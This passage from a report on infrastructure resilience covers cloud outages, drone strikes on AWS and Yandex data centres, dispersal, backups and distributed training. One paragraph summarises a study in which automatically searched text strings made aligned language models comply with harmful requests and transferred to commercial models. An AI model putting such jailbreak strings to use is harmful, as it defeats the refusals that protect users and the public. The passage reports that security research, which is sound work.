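| Average share of machines lost | 10% | 10% |

As with copies of model weights, the best choice depends on whether the owner is more afraid of outages or theft. The mixture is better for a hospital that can manage with half its computers but not with none, and worse for a laboratory whose secrets are readable from any machine, because a thief needs only one way in.

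Using an uncommon system offers less protection than it once did. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

In 2007, the US Air Force was moving to a single standard desktop and asked for advice on the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 18 speakers. The participants favoured the standard desktop as a defence against attacks on badly configured machines. They believed these attacks were the most common kind, though they had no data to confirm it. But they expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the shared software.

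Their answer was artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does. For example, it can place data at different positions in memory, so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. Staff still have only one product to learn and manage. However, an attack can still succeed by chance, and a failed one usually crashes the program, so the defence is better at protecting secrets than at keeping the service running.

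### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that maintained the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. One program in that system periodically drew up a plan listing the addresses to publish, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, applied the plans. An availability zone is one or more data centres with separate power, cooling and networking, meant to fail independently of the region's other zones.

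1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. The record was left with no addresses, and no copy could apply another plan until engineers intervened.

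AWS had installed three copies for resilience, but an interaction between two of them caused the fault. Running the copies in separate zones could not contain the fault because all three wrote to the same record.

DynamoDB became unreachable to new connections at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and recovered by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until 2:20 p.m. Computers that customers were already renting kept running. To start new ones, AWS first had to renew its control records for a very large number of physical servers, and the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. Delays in setting up network connections then made working equipment fail health checks, and automatic failover took it out of service until engineers switched the failover off.

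The effects reached beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of one AWS data service in every region could not use a common sign-in method because it relied on a component in Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's own video and music services also failed. AWS publicly lists 18 major events since 2011 and names the Virginia region, its oldest, in 11 of them.

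### The Cloudflare outage and the failures of 2026

Cloudflare uses machines in many countries to deliver and protect websites. On 18 November 2025, one faulty file disrupted its whole network. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A routine query then returned duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file used to detect automated visitors. The company sent this file to all its machines every few minutes to respond quickly to new attacks. The software that handled traffic allowed for 200 entries, well above the usual number of about 60, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

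Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

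Cloudflare happened to be running two versions of its traffic software, and both read the bad file. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept working but scored every visitor as a bot, so it turned away real people only on sites that blocked suspected bots. The difference between the versions reduced the harm, although both failures had the same cause.

A Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 lasted longer than either. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their email for nearly a day, while *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts the length at over 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of its email gateways. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams had moved to the same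 gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The gateways should have handled this load, but the defect made them stop responding. The outage also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a system meant to contain the damage also failed.

Most of the large outages in 2026 came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling faults, though Haranas's list for the year also includes drone strikes on AWS data centres. In February, a Cloudflare clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 address blocks belonging to Cloudflare customers from the internet's routing system.

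Deutscher reports that US officials linked the run of outages in November 2026 to the volume of patches companies were installing as AI models found thousands of software flaws. Microsoft's account only partly supports this, since it describes a hidden defect and heavy load. But hurried patching could plausibly cause simultaneous outages by itself, because many organisations install the same change at nearly the same time.

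### The same pattern in AI

Many companies build AI products by sending requests to a model that another company runs. If that model goes down, every product built on it loses the same function, and if the model consistently makes some mistake, they all make it too. Haranas's list of the ten largest outages of 2026 includes a series of outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and an outage of Google's Gemini. A government can also withdraw a model from all its users at once. Healey describes a brief federal shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in 2026.

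Rival models also share dependencies other than cloud providers. The Cloudflare failure affected OpenAI and Anthropic on the same morning, so a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of text that made small, openly available models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They then tested the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The success rate was up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou, Wang and colleagues suggested that the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

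Developers have since replaced all those models and strengthened their defences, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The more informative spread between suppliers suggests that some pairs of models share many weaknesses and others few, and that a common source of training data may be one reason. A buyer cannot tell from the company names how many weaknesses two models share, and would have to test both with the same attacks.

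The programs that run the models also share code. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that developers had copied an unsafe way of receiving data from one AI project to another. The same weakness appeared in serving software from Meta and Nvidia and in two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang. Madhavapeddy and colleagues see the success of open source as one reason for monoculture across the internet, because it encourages programmers to reuse code. Reuse also lets one repair help everyone, if each project learns of the flaw and installs the fix.

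Chips are the hardest shared part to replace. A design defect at Nvidia or a manufacturing defect at TSMC could affect competing laboratories and clouds at the same time. Software updates can work around some hardware faults, though they often slow the chips down. Other faults would require new chips from the same few factories.

Defence may become another shared dependency. Healey expects AI-driven security to work best when it is centralised, because a large provider sees more attacks. Most countries would then rely on a few American or Chinese companies to protect their hospitals and power grids, and a fault or a political decision at one company could remove that protection from many countries at once.

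### What the remedies would cost

Using several model suppliers protects a customer against a fault, price rise or shutdown at any one of them. But the customer has to test its product on each model, adjust its instructions, and repeat the work whenever a supplier releases a new version. Confidential data also goes to more companies, which raises the chance of a leak, as in the table above. The extra work and risk are worthwhile only if the suppliers don't share the same weaknesses, so a buyer needs to know which clouds, delivery networks and serving programs each one uses. Suppliers may not disclose all of this.

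Customers can protect themselves by switching suppliers only to the extent that the remaining suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose a supplier that handles 40% of all requests fails. The others, which had been handling 60%, would have to take on two-thirds more work. Suppliers are unlikely to keep that many AI chips idle. A cheaper fallback is to run a smaller model on the customer's own machines, which would do the essential tasks less well, or to have staff do them by hand using a written procedure.

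A fallback also has to work under the conditions of a real failure. AWS's support website moved to another region as planned during the October outage, but it still locked out customers because a system that checked their accounts returned wrong results, and the designers had prepared only for it to return none. Krebs on Security (2025) suggests that Cloudflare's customers ask what emergency changes their staff improvised during the November outage, whether those changes are still in place, and what the fallback is for next time. Regular rehearsals would reveal some of these problems, but they would take staff time and occasionally cause interruptions themselves.

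Isolation between components limits how far a fault can spread. After its outage, AWS said it would cap how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks failed, and Cloudflare promised more switches to turn off a faulty feature everywhere. A company can also release each change to a small group of machines first. An AI provider could similarly give a new model or safety filter to a few per cent of users before the rest. But isolated groups of machines cannot share spare capacity, so each needs its own.

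Gradual release also slows urgent repairs. Healey reports that in five years the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen from ten months to three hours. A company that takes a day to release a patch may have most of its machines exposed when attacks begin, but a bad patch sent to every machine within an hour can stop them all. A sensible compromise would be to release security fixes in minutes or hours and routine changes over days. Cloudflare's faulty file belonged to a security product that needed frequent updates, so even urgent changes need an automatic check, and machines should be able to go back to the previous version.

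Deliberately varying software addresses shared flaws directly. Madhavapeddy and colleagues imagine internet software that keeps mutating while following the common protocols. The drawbacks are harder debugging, more testing, and crashes when an attack fails. Schneider noted in 2008 that nobody had a reliable way to measure diversity, so buyers could not tell how much protection they were getting. Software that serves AI models could use these methods today. Varying the model itself is much more expensive, because a copy with slightly altered weights would probably keep most of the original's weaknesses, while an independent model needs its own training run and perhaps its own data.

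The last proposal is to limit the damage from failures that still get through. Micah Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, describes the approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory, where he works. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out what each depends on, and redesign the system so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. A data centre might have a mechanical cut-off that protects its cooling equipment regardless of commands from the control software. A bank might put a daily limit on an AI agent's payments and enforce it in a separate system that the agent cannot change.

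Steffenson argues that a one-time redesign increasingly compares well with open-ended spending on defence, but he gives no figures. Old equipment may be expensive to alter, and limits remove some of the convenience that led companies to connect their systems. An agent with a low payment limit will sometimes have to wait for a person. Still, this remedy depends less than the others on guessing which parts will fail together. If the same flaw let an attacker take over 10,000 agents, each with a limit of $100 a day, the loss could not exceed $1 million a day, as long as the software enforcing the limits did not share the flaw.

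## Spreading data centres out

Cloud companies build data centres some distance apart so that a single fire, flood or local power cut disables only one of them. This spacing failed against drones twice in 2026, at Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March and at those of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, in October.

### Why AI data centres are large and fixed

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says data centres are vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. An average data centre has about 100,000 square feet of floor space, and those that train leading AI models can be much larger because of their need for power, cooling and links between chips.

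Colossus 2, the largest AI site, has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers alone. A supply of that size usually requires new high-voltage lines, substations or power plants, which can take years to build. Developers look for the few places that can provide that much power, then install as many chips there as the supply will support.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A site that removed one gigawatt of heat only by evaporating water would use about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Many sites use far less because they recirculate their coolant, but they need large banks of fans and chillers.

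During training, thousands of chips have to combine their results at every step. A signal in optical fibre takes about a microsecond to travel 100 metres and back, and about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. High-capacity links are also cheaper over short distances, so the simplest arrangement is to put all the chips on one campus. Answering users' questions is easier to spread out, because each request needs only a small group of chips, which can be almost anywhere.

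### How cloud regions use availability zones

A cloud region is a group of data centres that serve one area. Each region is divided into availability zones that are meant to fail independently. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) apart, share no generators or cooling equipment, and draw power from independent substations. AWS also updates the zones' software at different times, so that a bad update does not reach them all at once.

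The zones have to be close enough for synchronous replication, in which a database stores each change in two places before confirming it. Suppose a passenger pays for a taxi through an app. The app confirms the payment only when both zones have recorded it, so if one building burns down a second later, the other has a complete record. This slows each change, because it has to wait for a signal to reach the other zone and return.

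A round trip over 100 kilometres of fibre takes at least a millisecond. In Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*, an AWS executive gave a target of about one millisecond for the round trip. Over 5,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from the Gulf to Germany, it takes at least 50 milliseconds. A program that recorded 1,000 payments one after another, waiting each time for the distant copy to confirm, would spend 50 seconds waiting instead of one. Companies that keep a copy in a distant region therefore usually let it lag behind, and accept that they may lose the last few seconds or minutes of data in a disaster.

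Three zones give good protection if their failures are independent. Suppose each is out of action 1% of the time. The chance that at least two are out together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, which is 2.6 hours a year. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance, at any given time, that a single attack has disabled two zones. The total rises to about 1.03%, or 90 hours a year, which is more than 34 times as much. Almost all the risk now comes from the attack, so making each zone more reliable hardly helps. Halving the zones' ordinary failures would only reduce the total to about 1.01%.

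AWS's list of shared events that its zones should withstand includes power cuts, loss of water, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. The AWS executive said that extra distance brings diminishing returns after a handful of miles. That is reasonable for a fire or a tornado, which affects a small area, but a drone that can fly hundreds of kilometres can reach every zone in a region.

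### The strikes on AWS in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for a US and Israeli military campaign. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as first saying only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to the building, including its generators. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

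According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

| Part of AWS | Early March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
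|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone mec1-az2 | Badly impaired | Data held only there is lost |
| UAE, zone mec1-az3 | Badly impaired | AWS still working on recovery |
| UAE, zone mec1-az1 | Working, but some services affected | AWS still working on recovery |
| Bahrain region | One zone without power, others working | Data held only in the region is lost |

The strikes damaged the buildings' structures and power supplies, and water from fire suppression did further harm. The third UAE zone was still working, but some of its services depended on the other two.

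AWS's forecasts became less optimistic over the first two days. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of the status messages for Bahrain, shows that AWS first expected recovery to take "many hours", then at least a day. By the morning of 3 March it had no new estimate. AWS first told customers to use another zone in Bahrain, then suggested another region, and finally recommended that they move their work out of the Middle East.

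AWS also tried to restore services through software before the buildings were repaired. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reports that, a few days in, AWS's main storage service was improving for new files but still could not reliably retrieve files stored earlier.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large UAE banks and two payment companies among the customers that reported disruption, and says the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down. These were mostly ordinary cloud customers rather than AI developers, so the case is evidence about how data centres withstand attack, but not about how an attack would affect a large training run.

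Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second zone in Bahrain was disrupted in April, after the first strike, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. It promised news in the coming months about restoring UAE services, and its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

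Most customers in both regions had already moved elsewhere. AWS said they had restored backups or copied data that was still accessible, but it did not say how many had failed to do so. Customers with no copy outside the destroyed equipment lost their data. A second copy in another zone could have been enough in the UAE, but not in Bahrain, where the damage covered several zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services are designed to withstand. A customer there could therefore have lost everything despite following the usual advice to use several zones.

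The Bahrain zones also failed weeks apart, so an attacker can defeat the design by hitting a second zone before engineers have repaired the first. If a repair takes six months instead of a day, the attacker has about 180 times as long to do this. Cable operators can often repair a break within days or weeks, but a burnt-out data centre may need new power equipment, cooling and chips.

### The strikes on Yandex in October 2026

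Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres, in the towns of Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. The drones hit all three sites even though the towns are at least 200 kilometres apart, twice the greatest distance between AWS's zones.

The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely and several sections of the Kaluga site stopped working. Users in at least six countries had problems. Yandex's payment customers could not transfer or withdraw money, its taxi drivers could not cash out their earnings, and its email and food-delivery services were also disrupted. Two federal systems, which track animal health and pesticides, went into emergency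 mode, although the agency in charge blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region.

Search, maps, email and the Alisa voice assistant were gradually returning by 10 October, some with limits. The cloud business, which had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, was still in emergency mode on 12 October and was restricting requests for extra capacity. Yandex had by then arranged with three rivals, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to speed up the transfer of affected customers to their services. But the rivals faced the same threat. ServerNews reported a later drone attack on one of VK's data centres, in an article linked from its *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

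Yandex restored access to stored data over about a month. By 23 October it had restored 90.47% of its cloud customers' data, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» почти полностью восстановил доступ к данным клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026). On 10 November it put the figure at 97.16% and said the remaining 2.84% could not be recovered, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from the company's 2025 results that the loss could be around 100,000 terabytes.

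These percentages come from Yandex alone. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that the company did not say how it calculated them, how much data they represented or how many customers were affected. Yandex also said that customers who used its backup tools lost no data. If so, backups prevented permanent data loss, although customers with and without them may have been without service for some time.

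There is more disagreement about the chips. The three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. The machines run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design from 2020. Trade restrictions make them hard for Russia to replace.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), first published by the science outlet T-invariant, cites four specialists who were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. They reasoned that soot, which conducts electricity and corrodes metal, could have settled on circuit boards even where flames did not reach. They said cleaning might take months and replacing the Nvidia chips years.

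Eleven days later, Yandex said all three machines were undamaged. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that the company had removed them and was setting them up at new locations. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the three could work in separate places because they had never formed a single cluster.

The specialists inferred damage from the cooling design without inspecting the machines, and Yandex had a commercial reason to play down its losses, so neither account is conclusive. But even on Yandex's account, the machines were out of use for weeks. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company describing what they would do "once brought back online". If Yandex's statement is true, it also shows that an owner who cannot save a building can still save scarce chips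 by moving them.

Other equipment was hard to replace too. The Insider, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that deliveries could take six months and that buying large numbers of servers before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible. Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast at the end of October. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes had also reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

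### The UAE's revised AI campus

The UAE and American companies originally planned to build the Gulf's largest AI project on a single site, a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start working in 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target.

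*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six unnamed people familiar with the plans. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attacks, and the later phases would be built elsewhere.

Officials were also considering putting some data centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military records, inside mountains. The sources mentioned interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go underground for the same reason.

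G42 neither confirmed nor denied the dispersal, saying that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and timing, so the redesign is best treated as a serious proposal rather than a final plan.

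Like Baran's plan, the reported plan replaces one important centre with several equal ones. An attacker who destroys one of ten equal sites removes only a tenth of the capacity.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects, because Baran's stations were small and cheap and his simulated network had 324 of them. Dividing 5 gigawatts among ten sites would put 500 megawatts at each, not far below the 636 megawatts at Microsoft's Atlanta site, the fifth largest in the world, so every site would still be an attractive target. Dividing it among 324 sites would leave about 15 megawatts at each, far too little for the largest training runs unless developers could split them between sites.

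Unlike Baran's relays, the surviving sites would need spare chips to take over the lost work. The damage would also be correlated, whereas Baran assumed it would be independent. Sites in one small country share an adversary, an air-defence network and probably a power grid, so they are likely to come under attack in the same week.

### Dispersal and reserve capacity

Dispersal reduces the reserve capacity a company has to pay for. If the company divides its computing among *n* equal sites, the extra capacity it needs to survive the loss of *k* of them is *k*/(*n* − *k*) of the computing it requires.

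| Number of sites | Extra capacity to survive losing one | Extra capacity to survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | not possible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 11% |

The first phase of the UAE project costs $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 5-gigawatt network of ten sites would need about $17 billion of extra capacity to survive the loss of one site and about $38 billion to survive the loss of two. Using this extra capacity for work that can stop at short notice would recover part of the cost, but operators could not rent it to customers who need guaranteed service.

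These figures assume that an attacker can destroy a fixed number of sites. If smaller sites are also easier to destroy, the advantage of dispersal may disappear. If an attacker can always destroy 30% of the sites, the owner needs 43% extra capacity whether there are ten sites or a hundred. Dispersal is therefore most useful if each additional strike costs the attacker a lot, and least useful if the attacker has plenty of cheap drones and can reach every site.

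Smaller sites also cost more to run for the same amount of computing. Each one needs its own grid connection, backup power, guards and maintenance staff, and finding ten suitable places may take longer than finding one. Wolde-Lule, in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don’t help*, goes further and argues for many small data centres close to users. He is a director of a company that supplies power equipment, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Small data centres could suit services that run small models, such as transcription or a customer helpline, but answering even one question with a very large model may take more chips than a small site has.

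After its losses, Yandex began spreading its cloud across new independent sites in Russia's regions. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex is keeping the locations secret. Secrecy may delay an attack, but large data centres are difficult to hide, and Gallos and colleagues found that an attacker with only partial knowledge of a network can still do great damage.

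### Hardening and air defence

Stronger buildings reduce the damage from each strike, and in some places they are fairly easy to obtain. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so it would have to dig or build in its few mountain ranges. Underground data centres still need electricity and cooling, so burying the chips protects only part of what they depend on.

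Delay may be a bigger drawback of building underground than the added construction cost. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a project that finishes a year late would compete with sites more than three times as powerful as those it was designed to match. The time needed to dig a tunnel matters less for a data centre that holds government records than for one that trains the newest models, which may be why the reported plan reserves the mountains for sensitive data.

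Active defence protects existing buildings as well as new ones, but owners cannot rely on it alone. It has to work almost every time, because one drone can start a fire. As an illustration, suppose 20 drones arrive and a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each drone, the chance is still about 18%.

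Dispersal also makes data centres harder to protect with air defences. One set of interceptors can cover a ten-square-mile campus, but ten sites far apart may need ten sets. Interceptors are scarce in wartime, and a government may prefer to place them around cities, airports and military bases. A country therefore has to choose between one valuable site with strong air defences and several less valuable sites with weak ones.

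Someone also has to pay for protecting data centres. The Insider reports that Russian operators have begun buying anti-drone equipment and that the industry expects them to pass the cost on to customers. Insurance for data centres in the Gulf has also become more expensive. Unlike an internet operator's spare routes, blast-resistant walls and interceptors bring in no revenue in peacetime, so a company that builds them has higher costs than a competitor that does not. This is an argument for public funding or common standards, because without them the least protected operator can charge the lowest price.

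### Backups in other regions and countries

Copying data to another region is usually the cheapest of these measures, and the 2026 attacks provide the best evidence that it works. Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, and Yandex reported no losses among customers who had used its backup tools. Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines (the computers that customers rent). Previously, customers had to turn them on themselves. Many AWS customers also had to arrange their own remote copies, and some discovered only after the strikes that they had none.

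Backups have to be made before an attack. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second would take about three months to copy the 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost, but under three minutes to copy a two-terabyte AI model. An AI developer can therefore back up its most valuable file easily and cheaply, though each extra copy raises the risk of theft. The backup is also of little use without enough chips to run the model.

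Customers who want to recover quickly therefore need a claim on capacity in the other region as well as a copy of their data. They can rent machines there permanently, which is expensive, or sign an agreement that gives them priority in an emergency. These agreements may fail if every customer in the damaged region uses them on the same day.

Some customers are required by law to keep their data in the country. Christian describes banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf that had to either wait for damaged sites to recover or restore their services abroad and risk heavy fines. Governments have these laws because data held abroad is open to foreign courts and intelligence agencies, and a foreign government could cut off access during a dispute.

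A second region in the same country avoids that problem, but it works better in large countries than in small ones. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometres long, so sites there can't be as far apart as AWS allows its zones to be. Even in Russia, a distance of more than 200 kilometres between sites was not enough.

Encryption partly solves this problem, as it does for backups of model weights. A hospital could store encrypted records abroad and keep the key at home. This would preserve the data but not keep the service running, because the hospital could not use the records abroad without the key. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether storing an encrypted copy abroad counts as exporting the data.

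Governments can also agree on special protection for foreign sites. Estonia keeps copies of essential state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. This suits a small country with trusted allies, but it depends on those allies remaining friendly. A government could store the weights of AI models that its public services rely on in the same way, and reserve enough chips nearby to run the most urgent services. It would have to decide in advance which services those were, because reserving capacity for all of them would cost almost as much as building everything twice.

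## One model across many sites

A developer that loses a data centre can start again from a backup of its model. If several sites had been training the model together, the work might not have to stop. In this approach, called distributed training, machines at several sites train one model and exchange updates over a network. Companies are turning to it mainly because power is limited. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that the largest groups of AI chips are outgrowing single buildings and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on links between regions. Whether distributed training is also more resilient depends on how much the training method makes each site rely on the others.

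### Why ordinary training ties chips together

In ordinary, or synchronous, training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. Every step has three parts:

1. Each group works out how to change every weight so that the model would predict that group's text slightly better.
2. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
3. Every group applies the same average, so the copies stay identical.

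No group can begin the next step until every group has contributed to the average, so one slow or dead chip holds up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. On average, each chip caused an interruption only about once every six years, but with so many chips, the run kept stopping.

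Exchanging updates between distant sites also takes a long time. A model of 100 billion weights at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to cross a link of 10 gigabits a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and then needs an exchange, the chips compute for 10 seconds in every 170, or 6% of the time. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which adds about 3% to the total time. Common averaging methods send about twice the size of the model over each link, so the waits could be twice as long, which would add about 6% with exchanges every 500 steps.

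### Training with fewer exchanges

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that rare exchanges can work. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains in the ordinary way on its own chips, and the sites combine their results only occasionally:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the text for up to 500 steps without contacting the others.
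3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives the amount by which it has lowered or raised each weight.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An outer update uses the average to change the shared weights, and every site continues from the result.

If *w* is the old value of a weight, *w*ₘ is its new value at site *m*, and there are *M* sites, the average difference is

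Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(*w* − *w*ₘ).

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and four sites end the round with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The weight fell by 0.09 on average, so simple averaging would set it to 0.91. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which is part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls a little further. Momentum produced much better models than simple averaging. With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched the results of synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

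Later versions also avoid the wait by sending the model in pieces. If the model of 100 billion weights is divided into 24 pieces, each piece is about 8.3 gigabytes and takes less than seven seconds to cross the 10-gigabit link. A site can send one piece during each 10-second step without pausing its computation.

Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divide the weights into blocks of 4,096 and send only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would need at full precision. Each participant keeps most of what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes that recur in every round eventually grow large enough to send.

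Researchers disagree about how much these savings reduce quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to calculate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing. Extending the trend suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site for the same result, though nobody has tested this. Google more recently found almost no loss with eight groups, but it tested models of at most 9 billion weights. A company with a handful of large sites therefore risks less quality loss than a network of thousands of volunteers.

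### When a site drops out

The original DiLoCo could handle machines joining or leaving between rounds, but at each exchange every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends its progress to a central program, the synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived and gives an absent group a weight of zero. If the third site in the example above fails, the other three differences average 0.08, and simple averaging gives 0.92 instead of 0.91. When the site returns, it copies the current state from another group and resumes training.

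Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe this as a choice between consistency and availability. Synchronous training requires every chip to have the same weights, so it has to stop when one chip is missing. Their method lets the copies of the weights differ for a while so that training can continue.

Not waiting for slower groups can also make the model worse, as a test with a mix of faster and slower chips showed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one group reported, that figure rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for slower groups brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

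To test the method under frequent failures, the team simulated chips that each broke down once a year on average, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the chips' time went into useful work.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, all chips needed | 72% | 27% |
| Synchronous, able to shrink to the working chips | 88% | 58% |
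| Decoupled, 2 groups | 94% | 70% |
| Decoupled, 8 groups | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled, 16 groups | 99% | 93% |

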